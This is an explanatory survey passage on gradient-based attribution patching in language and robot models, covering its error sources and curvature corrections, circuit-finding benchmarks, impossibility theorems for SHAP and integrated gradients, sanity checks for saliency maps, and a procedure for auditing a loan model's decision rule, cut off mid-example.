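*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes another way attention can hide a component's importance. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions with values of 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we suppress the first position's score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which has the same value, so the output is still 1. The output falls only if we suppress both scores.

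The gradient is also zero here. If s is the vector of attention weights and g_k is the slope of the output with respect to weight k, the slope with respect to score j is

s_j · Σ s_k·(g_j − g_k),

where the sum runs over the other positions. Positions with the same value have the same g, so their differences vanish, and any other position contributes little because its weight is close to zero.

As with the earlier function where either input is enough, the zero gradient correctly predicts the effect of changing one score alone. It misleads only researchers who want to know the positions' combined effect, for example because they plan to remove many components at once.

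Edin and colleagues designed their method, GIM, for that purpose. During the backward pass, GIM recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature, which means it divides the scores by a number greater than 1 to make the weights more even. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, the slope for the first position is 0.0017. Dividing the scores by 5 changes the weights to 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, and the expression above rises to 0.066. Edin and colleagues chose this adjustment by experiment, looking for one that approximated the effect of removing several scores together.

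GIM also treats the scaling factor in normalisation layers as a constant, and it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. Edin and colleagues justify the halving with an input X = 3 that produces a query of 4X = 12 and a key of 5X = 15, whose product is 180. Setting X to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient at X = 3 is 120, which predicts a fall of 3 × 120 = 360. Halving the gradient corrects this exactly, but only when X is set to zero. If X falls from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, while the full gradient predicts a fall of 120 and half the gradient predicts 60.

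### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that most of the error comes from the rest of the network, not from the component where the patch takes place. The second-derivative rule shows why the two can differ. If a neuron applies a function f to its input z, and the later layers apply a function g to the result, the curvature of the whole is

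g'(f(z))·f''(z) + g''(f(z))·f'(z)².

A researcher who uses only the neuron's own curvature, f'', ignores how the later layers scale it and leaves out the second term entirely.

Zhang and Wang compared f'', a neuron's own curvature, with the curvature of the full network in three models. The full curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. When they used f'' to correct the estimates, the errors exceeded 750%, worse than with no correction. They conclude that earlier repairs such as AtP* and GIM are incomplete because they deal only with local effects. The evidence supports this for a neuron's own curvature, but it doesn't directly test AtP*, which recalculates the softmax exactly. They left AtP* out of their main comparison because it works with different components.

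Zhang and Wang tested GIM, and its estimates for single heads were significantly worse than those of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, GIM's error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. They note that GIM aims instead to find groups of connections that work together.

### A score for unreliable estimates

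The curvature term can also serve as a warning. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the estimate:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |estimate|.

Despite the name, a higher score means a less reliable estimate. A score near 0 means curvature barely changes the estimate. A score near 1 means the correction for curvature is about as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign.

The score was tested on 3,600 attention heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, with an estimate counted as bad if it was wrong by more than 50%. With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40% of the components. It caught 89% of the bad estimates, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. At these rates, out of 1,000 components it would flag 400, of which 144 would have bad estimates, and it would miss 18 bad estimates among the other 600. A low score is therefore fairly reassuring, since only about 3% of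 unflagged estimates are bad, while a flag is mainly a reason to check the estimate.

The score separated good estimates from bad ones much better after Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects. This is partly because dividing by an estimate close to zero can produce a huge score even when nothing important is wrong.

### Correcting for curvature

Adding the curvature term to the estimate gives a second-order correction:

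corrected estimate = δ·∇M + ½ δᵀHδ.

Software can compute this correction without forming the whole Hessian. It takes the dot product of the gradient and δ, then differentiates the result to get Hδ. For the product of query and key above, the correction is exact for any change in X because the second derivative is constant.

A single correction can overshoot when the curvature varies over the course of the patch. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the patch into equal steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at the start of each. Under their smoothness assumption, using K steps reduces the maximum error by a factor of K². The table applies the single correction and the stepped version to the attention weight from the earlier example and to another whose score falls from 2 to −4.

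| Score | Slope times change | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Exact change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to −1 | −0.040 | −0.158 | −0.745 | −0.724 |
| 2 to −4 | −0.630 | −2.069 | −0.884 | −0.863 |

In the second row, the one-step correction turns a reasonable estimate into an impossible one, since a weight of 0.88 cannot fall by 2.07. The five-step version is within 3% of the exact change in both rows.

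Zhang and Wang found the same pattern in language models. They measured each method's average error on the five heads with the largest true effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the "later year" task, the model completes a sentence about a war that lasted from one year to another, and in the factual task it completes a statement of fact.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
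|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Pythia-410M, later year | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later year | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | not run |
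| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |

The one-step correction reduced the error in every case except the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, where the error more than doubled. Zhang and Wang attribute the increase to patches so large that the local approximation no longer holds.

Here, the path for integrated gradients runs from a to a′, for one head at a time. On the smaller models, integrated gradients was about as accurate as the five-step correction for the same number of backward passes. The two methods tied in seven comparisons, and the correction won in two. Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B, estimating that each task would take about 25 days on one graphics processor. But by their own count, ten steps of integrated gradients and five steps of the correction both take ten backward passes per head, so the number of passes doesn't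 explain why they could run only the correction.

An error in one estimate can change which components researchers study. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 (L4H11) has the seventh-largest true effect on the indirect-object task, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. A researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have missed it. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the correction raised its rank to 12th.

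### What the correction leaves

On factual tasks, attribution patching was wrong by 42% to 69% across the five models, and the five-step correction reduced the error only to between 32% and 64%. Integrated gradients did no better on the three models where Zhang and Wang ran it. For both the factual and later-year tasks, Zhang and Wang made the reference prompt by replacing one word with a random token, so the random replacement alone cannot explain the difference between the tasks.

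The correction also loses much of attribution patching's speed advantage. One backward pass provides the gradients for all heads, but each head's curvature term needs its own calculation, because the full Hessian includes interactions between heads. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for the one-step version. Exact patching takes one forward pass per head, so a researcher with a shortlist of heads can measure their true effects with less computation than correcting the estimates would take.

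Zhang, Zheng and Wang's next paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), uses exact measurements instead. They found that on a single prompt the errors for many neurons have the same sign, so they patch a small, varied sample of neurons exactly and add the median error to every estimate they have not checked. They use their remaining exact measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

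With 256 measurements in a layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the new method reduced the average error by 17% on the indirect-object task, 26% on factual prompts and 20% on subject-verb agreement. The comparison method used the same computing time to measure more of the largest estimates, but made no corrections. On a smaller set of prompts, the new method also had lower errors than the second-order corrections and integrated gradients at the settings tested.

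The sample has to represent ordinary neurons. Zhang and colleagues had already measured the neurons with the largest estimates, but when they calculated the median from those, the error on the indirect-object task nearly doubled. Those neurons have unusual errors, so their median doesn't represent the rest.

Gradient estimates can also make similar errors from prompt to prompt. On factual prompts in two Qwen models, Zhang and colleagues measured the effects of attention heads on some prompts, then used the average errors in the estimates to correct each head's estimated average effect on new prompts. This reduced the error in the averages by 75% to 79% without any measurements on the new prompts. The same correction procedure raised the error by 52% on the indirect-object task in one of the models, so a correction that works on one task needs testing before use on another.

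### Two robot models with opposite results

How well attribution patching works can depend heavily on the model. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They altered the instructions, for example by substituting a synonym, swapping "left" for "right", or deleting the text. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each layer of the movement-generating part contributed to the resulting change, and ran exact patching on a subset of the layers.

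The estimates had a correlation with the exact effects of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The worst errors came from swapped directions. In four layers of π0.5, the estimates were close to zero or slightly positive, while the exact effects were strongly negative. A researcher relying on the gradient would have got the sign of the effect wrong in the cases where the instruction mattered most. Leaving out the swapped directions raised the correlation for π0.5 only to 0.097, although the estimates then ranked the layers somewhat better.

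Wulff and Cangelosi patched the attention output of whole layers, and gradient estimates may be worse for such large components because the patches are bigger. But they patched whole layers in both models, so component size alone cannot explain the difference between the models. They could not have told from the estimates alone which model's were reliable.

### When a part has more effect than the whole

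Exact interventions can also mislead if researchers use training to choose what to patch. In distributed alignment search, researchers train a direction in an activation so that copying only the component along it from another prompt changes the answer. They usually treat a larger change as better evidence that the direction carries the concept they are looking for. Yet on CausalGym, a benchmark of grammar tasks, the method typically scores two to three times as high as copying the entire activation, which includes that component.

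Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, if we ignore curvature, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output the other way.

In their two-dimensional example, the activation changes by (1, 0) between the two prompts and the gradient is (1, 1). Copying the whole change raises the output by 1. Copying only the part along the direction halfway between these two vectors raises it by 1.207, and copying the perpendicular part lowers it by 0.207. The part along the halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole change because it also moves the activation by 0.354 along the second coordinate, which affects the output but is the same for both prompts. The perpendicular part moves the activation by the same amount in the opposite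 direction along that coordinate.

Training that rewards a larger effect favours directions like this. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, at the last activation before the output, a direction trained to change the judgement of a film review had 3.0 times the effect of replacing the whole review. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the training objective to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place, because copying involves no training.

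### Finding groups of components

Researchers often rank a model's components to find a circuit, a small group of components and connections that can perform a task without the rest of the model. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests how well different methods find circuits. Its tasks are naming the indirect object, adding and subtracting, answering multiple-choice questions about objects in the prompt, and answering school science questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring and results of a competition based on MIB.

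Each method ranks the model's components or connections. The benchmark keeps a fixed share of them, from 0.1% to 50%, and patches all the others with their values from a second prompt that has a different answer. If m is the gap in raw score between the two answers, the circuit's faithfulness is

(m for the circuit − m with everything patched) / (m for the full model − m with everything patched).

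A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit favours the correct answer as strongly as the full model does. The benchmark's performance score is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better. Its distance score is the area between that curve and 1, so lower is better.

A circuit can have a high performance score without behaving like the model. Suppose three components add 3, 1 and −2 to the gap, and patching everything leaves a gap of zero. The full model's gap is 2, but a circuit that leaves out the third component has a gap of 4 and a faithfulness of 2. This difference worsens the circuit's distance score but improves its performance score.

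The table gives performance scores for the three combinations on which Arad and colleagues report exact patching of every connection.

| Ranking method | GPT-2, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, indirect object | Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Attribution patching | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients between the two inputs | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
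| Integrated gradients between the two activations | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |

Integrated gradients between the inputs beat plain attribution patching on performance in all eleven combinations of model and task. On distance, it was better in four, equal in four and worse in three. It also beat exact patching on performance in both Qwen columns. This is possible because the benchmark patches most of the model at once. Exact patching measures each connection while everything else runs normally, and these individual effects, though accurate, are not necessarily the best guide to the effect of patching many connections together.

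Attribution patching's score of 0.26 is about what a random ranking would get. Yet on the distance score for the same task, it got 0.15, compared with 0.72 for a random ranking. The distance score uses a ranking by size alone, so the estimates may have identified influential connections but given many of them the wrong sign.

Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the speed of attribution patching but replaces the ordinary gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of rules for dividing credit among the inputs to each operation. DeepLIFT similarly replaces slopes. Edin and colleagues point out that one earlier version of the rules treats attention weights as constants and so ignores whatever a component does by changing them. Zhang and Wang left RelP and AtP* out of their comparison of single-head errors, so their results do not show how RelP's estimates compare with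 exact patching.

### Learning which components to keep

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking directly by giving each component a score, which starts at zero. At every training step, the method picks a random budget k and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. For example, with scores of 2, 0 and −2 and a budget of 1.5, the weights are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. Each component's activation becomes a mixture of its normal value and its value on the other prompt, and the weight sets the share of the normal value. The method then runs the model and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because the budget varies, one set of scores produces circuits of every size, each nested within the next.

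The first adjustment to the scores depends on slope times change, as in attribution patching, but measured on the partly patched model. One training step, averaged over random budgets, gives a version of integrated gradients. At later steps, the method measures the slopes again after the scores have changed, with many components partly patched at once, so it can also learn which components work well together.

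On MIB's hidden test set, the method had an average performance score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It is much better at the benchmark's main task, but the size of its lead should be interpreted with care because the training maximises the same gap between raw scores that the benchmark measures. A score far above 1 means that the gap in favour of the correct answer is much larger in the circuits than in the full model. Optimising for a larger effect will produce one, as with the directions that Tanyel and Ayvaz studied.

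Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the performance score has no upper limit and gives most weight to large circuits. They therefore also measured how often circuits of different sizes still ranked the correct answer higher, giving small circuits more weight. On this measure, their method did better than integrated gradients for some kinds of component and slightly worse for others. The method's scores only rank components, so a researcher who wants to know how much one head changes the output still has to patch that head.

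### Circuit tracing and frozen attention

Circuit tracing, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, draws a graph of how internal features affect one another and the output on a particular prompt. The features come from a separate network trained to imitate parts of the model. The method freezes the attention patterns at their values on that prompt to make the effects between features linear. The graph therefore shows what information flows through those patterns, but not how features helped to create them.

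Suppose an attention head copies names to the output, and its attention weights are 0.9 on "Jessica" and 0.1 on "Michael". The head adds 4 times the difference between these weights, or 3.2, to the gap in raw score between the two names. An earlier feature detects that "Michael" has already appeared twice and shifts the head's attention away from it. Without that feature, both weights would be 0.5 and the head would add nothing to the gap. The feature therefore accounts for the full 3.2, but its effect through this head is zero when the attention weights are frozen.

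Perturbation tests can reveal this kind of omission. Researchers suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model, let the attention patterns change, and compare the new output with the graph's prediction. The tests also check whether the substitute network imitates the model accurately enough, because the graph describes the substitute while the intervention takes place in the model. The omitted part can be large. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that when learned directions inside a network had more effect than copying the whole activation, most of the extra effect came through changes in attention.

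### Where gradient estimates do well

Attribution patching is a good way to decide what to test first. Kramár and colleagues compared it with several alternatives, such as patching random subsets or blocks of components, in models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It found the most important components with less computation than any alternative, and was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text.

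Gradient estimates can rank components well even when their magnitudes are inaccurate. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang found an error of 52% for the five most important heads, but the overall ranking agreed with the true ranking better than in the other cases they report.

Gradient estimates are usually most reliable for small components, because each patch changes less of the model. Kramár and colleagues recommend them for heads and neurons, and ordinary patching for whole layers, which are fewer in number. For neurons, patching the value after the nonlinear function helps because it avoids approximating that function with a gradient. In Zhang and Wang's tests, correcting for curvature reduced the error by only 2% to 7% for values after the function, compared with 56% to 67% for values before it.

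The number of exact checks needed after ranking the components varies greatly between tasks. Zhang and colleagues measured Gemma-2-9B's neurons in order of their estimated effects until the total error fell to 1% of the total effect. Subject-verb agreement needed 32 measurements per layer, the indirect-object task 2,416, and factual prompts 5,664. To look for important components that the ranking missed, Kramár and colleagues suggest patching random subsets of the unchecked ones, which gives a statistical upper limit on the largest effect among them.

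## What attribution scores can and cannot prove

Integrated gradients and SHAP avoid one failure of the plain gradient, because they can give a high score to an input whose slope has fallen to zero. But *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; final version 2024) proves that their scores can be no better than guessing for predicting what the model would do if an input changed, which is how people often use them. The theorem covers every method with two properties that integrated gradients and SHAP share, so computing the scores more accurately would not help.

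### Different functions with the same score

The table compares four functions that a model with one input might compute. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1.

| Function | Score at 1 | Slope at 1 | Change in output from 1 to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | +1 | +0.2 |
| 4x up to 0.5, then 3 − 2x | 1 | −2 | −0.4 |
| 2x up to 0.5, then 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3x up to 0.5, then 3 − 3x | 0 | −3 | −0.6 |

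When a function has only one input and the scores add up to the change in output, that input's score must be f(1) − f(0), which is 1 for the first three functions. For the second function, integrated gradients averages a slope of 4 over the first half of the path and −2 over the second half, which gives 1.

If the input is an applicant's income, a score of 1 might lead her to expect that earning more would help. Under the second function it would hurt, and under the third it would make no difference. Knowing the outputs at 0 and 1 as well would not tell her which is true, because the first three functions give the same outputs at both points. The fourth function gives income a score of zero, even though its output at 1 is more sensitive to income than the output of any of the others.

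### The theorem

The first property is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the model's output minus its baseline output, or minus the average baseline output if there are many baselines.

The second property, linearity, concerns models that add up a separate function of each input, g1(x1) + … + gd(xd). Each input's score must then be the score that its own function would get alone. Together, the two properties completely determine the scores of such a model:

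score for input j = gj(xj) − average of gj over the baseline.

The theorem is about using scores to choose between two hypotheses about a model's behaviour near an input. For example, the first hypothesis might be that a small increase in income raises the output, and the second that it lowers the output. A test is any rule that looks at the scores and picks a hypothesis, perhaps partly at random. Its specificity is the probability that it picks the first hypothesis when the first is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it picks the second when the second is true. Both are worst cases, taken over all the models for which the hypothesis holds. The theorem states that

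sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

A rule that ignores the scores and guesses the second hypothesis 30% of the time does equally well, with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7.

The first two functions in the table are enough to prove the result for one input. Suppose a rule returns "lowers the output" with probability q when the score is 1. It is correct for the second function with probability q and for the first with probability 1 − q. Its worst-case sensitivity and specificity cannot exceed these values, so their sum is at most 1.

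The general proof constructs such pairs for other behaviours and for any number of inputs. It starts with a function that behaves as required near the input, then changes the function elsewhere until the score reaches a chosen value. Suppose a fifth of the baseline inputs lie in a region outside the neighbourhood of interest. Raising the function by 10 in that region raises its baseline average by 2 and so lowers the score by 2, but changes nothing near the input. Raising or lowering the function there by other amounts can produce any other score, so no score rules out any local behaviour.

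### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires a class of models that contains these bent functions, and neural networks easily meet this condition. A network needs only two ReLU units to compute the second function in the table, because that function equals 4·max(0, x) − 6·max(0, x − 0.5) for inputs of 0 or more.

Linear models do not meet the condition. If f(x) = wx + b, the score is w times the distance from the baseline, so anyone who knows that distance can work out w and predict the effect of every change. A weaker guarantee than linearity also helps. If a lender builds its model so that the output never reverses direction as income rises, a positive score for an income above the baseline shows that a further rise cannot lower the output.

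The proof also requires some of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, the first function in the table gets a score of 0.1 and the second gets −0.2. Both signs are correct because each score is a finite difference over a short step inside the neighbourhood. But a black image is far from most photographs, and the usual baseline for SHAP is a sample of the training data, most of which differs substantially from the case being explained.

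Within these limits, the hypotheses can describe several practical questions. In recourse, an applicant wants to know whether a feasible change to an input would improve her result. A developer searching for spurious features wants to know whether the model responds to something it should ignore, such as the background of a photograph. The third function in the table shows why a score cannot settle the developer's question. Its score is 1, although its output is flat everywhere above 0.5.

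### When the gradient does better

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it passes the same kind of test when the input changes are small enough. In the table, the slope at 1 gives the right direction for all four functions when the input increases or decreases by up to 0.5.

For larger changes, the score can be right when the slope is wrong. If the input to the second function falls from 1 to 0, the slope of −2 predicts that the output will rise by 2, but it falls by 1, as the score implies. With one input, the score is exact for a move to the baseline and the slope is exact for a tiny move, but neither determines the other. With several inputs, the score is not guaranteed to be exact even for a move to the baseline, as the earlier two-input examples showed.

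### How often the sign is wrong

The main theorem shows that a test based on scores must fail for some models, but not how often, which depends on the functions and on where the input lies.

Suppose f(x) = ax + bx², where a and b are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the baseline inputs have mean 0 and variance 1. The attribution score at x is ax + b(x² − 1), and the slope is a + 2bx.

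| Input x | Share of functions for which score and slope have opposite signs |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 11% |

At an input of 0.5, the sign of the attribution score matches the sign of the slope less often than chance. It matches much more often at 2, which is far from the average baseline input. But if the baseline is the training data, most of the cases people want explained are closer to that average.

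### Tests on trained networks

A worst case may be rare in practice, and training does not pick functions at random, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on real networks. The two tasks were recourse and finding spurious features. They found the true answers by running each network repeatedly on altered inputs. Integrated gradients and SHAP often did little better than guessing.

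Nobody designed the networks in these experiments to defeat the scores, so the results answer part of the objection. Scores can still be useful for some purposes. In the circuit-finding benchmark described earlier, for example, integrated gradients ranked connections far better than chance. The theorem rules out a guarantee for models in a rich class, so a claim that scores work for a particular kind of network and question needs evidence from that setting.

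Once an auditor has stated a question precisely enough to check a score, she can often answer the question by running the model, as the experiments did to establish the truth. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, and argue that repeated runs can then outperform more complicated attribution methods.

Training the scores for a stated task also avoids the theorem. Arora and colleagues point out that Matryoshka Attribution does this, and that its scores only rank components, so completeness does not constrain them. But avoiding the theorem does not guarantee success, and a ranking trained for one task may not be useful for a different question.

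### Heights and slopes

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, consider this kind of test ill-posed for SHAP because it evaluates a SHAP score as a slope. They interpret the score as a height, meaning how far an input lifts the output above its average.

Enouen and Liu give the example f = cos(2πx1) + sin(2πx2), with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The SHAP score for x1 is cos(2πx1), which is zero at x1 = 0.25, where the slope is −6.28, the steepest it gets. The zero is correct, because x1 contributes its average amount at that point, but a reader could easily conclude that the model ignores x1. To judge an input's overall importance, they advise checking whether its score stays at zero across the whole range of inputs.

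Enouen and Liu also prove that SHAP passes every test of this kind exactly when the models under consideration have no interactions between inputs. This is consistent with the table of one-input functions, where the scores fail even without interactions, because the table uses only one score per input. Enouen and Liu use the SHAP values at every point that can be reached by changing that input alone, which gives a curve. For the second function in the table, the curve rises to 2 at an input of 0.5 and then falls, so it shows the negative slope at 1. But every point on that curve is f(x) − f(0), so an auditor could get the same curve by plotting the model's outputs.

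To check whether SHAP can be trusted on a dataset, Enouen and Liu suggest training a generalised additive model with limited or no interactions on the same data. If it matches the original model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, they consider SHAP generally trustworthy for that dataset. If it falls well short, as it did when classifying birds in photographs, they advise caution. Matching predictions is the better test for an audit, because two equally accurate models can still treat individual applicants differently.

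People use SHAP scores as slopes, whether or not SHAP was meant to describe slopes. Günther and colleagues give the example of a doctor who uses the scores to judge how a patient's prognosis would change if someone acted on the highlighted feature. The scores don't support that conclusion unless the doctor knows more about the model.

### Which explanations narrow down a model's behaviour

Günther and colleagues extend their analysis of informative explanations from gradients to other methods. They require an informative explanation to rule out some pattern of predictions on a random sample. This is a weak requirement, and they describe it as necessary but far from sufficient for a useful explanation.

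SHAP does not meet this standard for decision trees of unlimited depth. A SHAP score depends on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that exactly match the case being explained on at least one input. With continuous inputs, a random sample will almost certainly contain no such points. A deep enough tree can therefore have the same SHAP scores whatever it predicts on the sample. A tree of depth 3 cannot do this because it has at most eight different outputs, so SHAP becomes informative.

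How much a counterfactual explanation proves depends on how the software finds it. If the software guarantees that it has found the closest input with a different decision, the explanation is informative even for complex models, because every nearer input must get the original decision. For example, if a refused applicant earns 30 and the closest approved income is 45, the model refuses every income above 15 and below 45. Most software searches for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest. If it finds that the model approves an income of 60, the decisions at 59 and 61 remain uncertain.

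Günther and colleagues prove that gradients and SHAP scores that are uninformative individually remain uninformative in any finite number, because a complex function can satisfy each explanation by changing in a tiny region. But their standard for informativeness requires certainty. A thousand similar gradients might make it much more likely that a function is smooth without proving it, and they leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work.

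Their negative result for gradients is compatible with the finding that gradients pass Bilodeau and colleagues' test, because the two results concern different distances. A gradient correctly describes almost any smooth function within a small enough neighbourhood, but if the slope can change arbitrarily fast, nobody can say in advance how small that neighbourhood must be. Günther and colleagues therefore recommend reporting an explanation together with information about the model's complexity or stability. They still consider explanations without such guarantees useful for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

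### Correlated inputs and equally good models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking of correlated inputs can always be faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of inputs). A computer has checked the proof in the formal language Lean. Suppose a lender has credit scores from two agencies that nearly always agree, and two equally accurate models, one relying mainly on the first score and the other mainly on the second. A faithful ranking must put a different score first for each model, so it cannot also be stable, which would require the same ranking for both.

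An auditor of one finished model doesn't need a ranking that is stable across models, because the ranking only has to describe that one. A researcher who wants to know which of two credit scores better predicts repayment does need a stable ranking, and should either treat the scores as tied or average over many models.

A non-zero score also doesn't prove that an input is related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome but help a model remove noise from another input. Suppose a clinic weighs patients clothed and separately records the weight of their clothes. A model can recover body weight by subtracting the second number from the first. The weight of the clothes then has a slope of −1 in the model, even if it is unrelated to body weight. Gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME (which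 fits a simple linear model to outputs near the input) all give such variables non-zero scores.

The score for the weight of the clothes is misleading to someone studying patients, but it is correct for an auditor, because the model does use that weight and would give a different answer if someone recorded it wrongly.

### When methods agree with one another

Agreement between several attribution methods is doubtful evidence that the scores are right, though analysts sometimes rely on it, because by the theorem all complete and linear methods must give identical scores to a model without interactions. For the second function in the table, these methods all give a score of 1, and none of them reveals the negative slope.

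*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and slope times input with the measured effects of intervening on a language model's features. A separate network had extracted these features from the model's activations. Closer agreement among the methods did not mean closer agreement with the measured effects, and most of the apparent links between scores and effects disappeared after a statistical correction.

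When researchers inserted sentiment into a text, the scores identified it at rates well above chance, but they failed to locate deletions. Scores for individual texts also predicted the direction of an effect better than scores averaged over many texts. But their apparent advantage in ranking features by importance came from how active the features were, not from ranking their causal effects better.

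### Sanity checks

An earlier test checks only whether an attribution method responds to what a model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two versions for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the attribution maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A map that hardly changes cannot help debug the model or explain how images relate to their labels.

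Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights to test whether attribution maps would change. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU, stayed almost the same however much of the network was randomised. The guided backpropagation maps also looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using a trained model.

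After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of a network's layers, the integrated gradients and slope times input maps for a photograph of a bird still showed its shape, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores stayed similar. But with the signs included, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply a slope by the pixel's value or its distance from the baseline, so the image can remain visible in the map even when the slopes are meaningless. A person judging the maps by eye could easily mistake the bird's outline for evidence that the network had recognised it.

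These checks are much weaker than the test in the theorem. A program that generated a random map from a network's weights would pass both, because its output would change whenever the weights did. Adebayo and colleagues used the checks to reject methods, and Sarpong and Commey describe them as necessary but not sufficient. One of the sample reports in Sarpong and Commey's checklist lists integrated gradients on an image classifier as complete, linear and passing the randomisation check, so a method could pass the check and still be subject to the theorem.

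The checks can also be unfair to a method or too generous. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites a 2023 criticism that maps can stay similar after randomisation because some of the image's structure survives in the network's activations, even with random weights. In the paper's own tests, the check was too generous to LIME and a sampled version of SHAP. The output of a fully randomised ResNet-50 did not change when these methods altered parts of the image, so both produced blank maps, which counted as having no similarity to the originals. That is the best possible result on the check, but any method that measures changes in the output would have achieved it.

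## How an auditor can test a decision rule

An auditor who can run a model can measure its counterfactual behaviour directly. The hard part is choosing which inputs to test, because most models accept far more than anyone could try.

### A procedure

1. **State the question.** "Does income matter?" is too vague to test. "If the recorded income of each applicant refused last year rose by $5,000, how many would the model approve?" specifies the change, its size, the population and the output. The output should be the one that affects people, which is the decision if the model only approves or refuses, and the probability if the lender also uses it to set interest rates. Fixing the size of the change in advance prevents anyone from choosing a convenient one later.
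2. **Screen with gradients.** If the auditor can compute gradients, they help to decide which inputs to test first. The auditor should compute them at many records and also test some randomly chosen inputs with small slopes.
3. **Measure the change.** The auditor runs the model on the original and altered records, recalculating any field that the lender's software derives from the altered one. The results should include how many decisions change in each direction, since opposite effects cancel out in an average.
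4. **Search for joint effects.** The auditor changes inputs in pairs and in larger groups, starting from several different records.
5. **Report what the tests did not cover.** The report should list the model version, the starting records, the sizes of the changes and the combinations that nobody tried.

The right test depends on the question.

| Audit question | Test |
|---|---|
| Would the model have approved this applicant if one recorded fact were different? | Run her record twice, with and without the change |
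| How much does a given change alter predictions across all applicants? | Forward marginal effects, with their spread as well as their average |
| Do two inputs act together? | Double differences from several starting records |
| Does the model use a particular field? | Change that field alone on many records |
| What could a refused applicant do to get approved? | Causal recourse: work out what her action would change, then run the model on the resulting record |
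| How often does the model break a stated rule in use? | A random sample of real cases |
| Can the model ever break the rule within a given range of inputs? | Every combination, or formal verification |
| Which part of a prompt led to a response? | Paired prompts, with many responses to each |
| Which internal component contributed to an output? | Gradient estimates and their reliability scores to make a shortlist, then activation patching |

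### A loan model with a hidden pair

Suppose a loan model has 20 yes/no inputs and rejects an application with probability

1/(1 + exp(6 − 12ab)),

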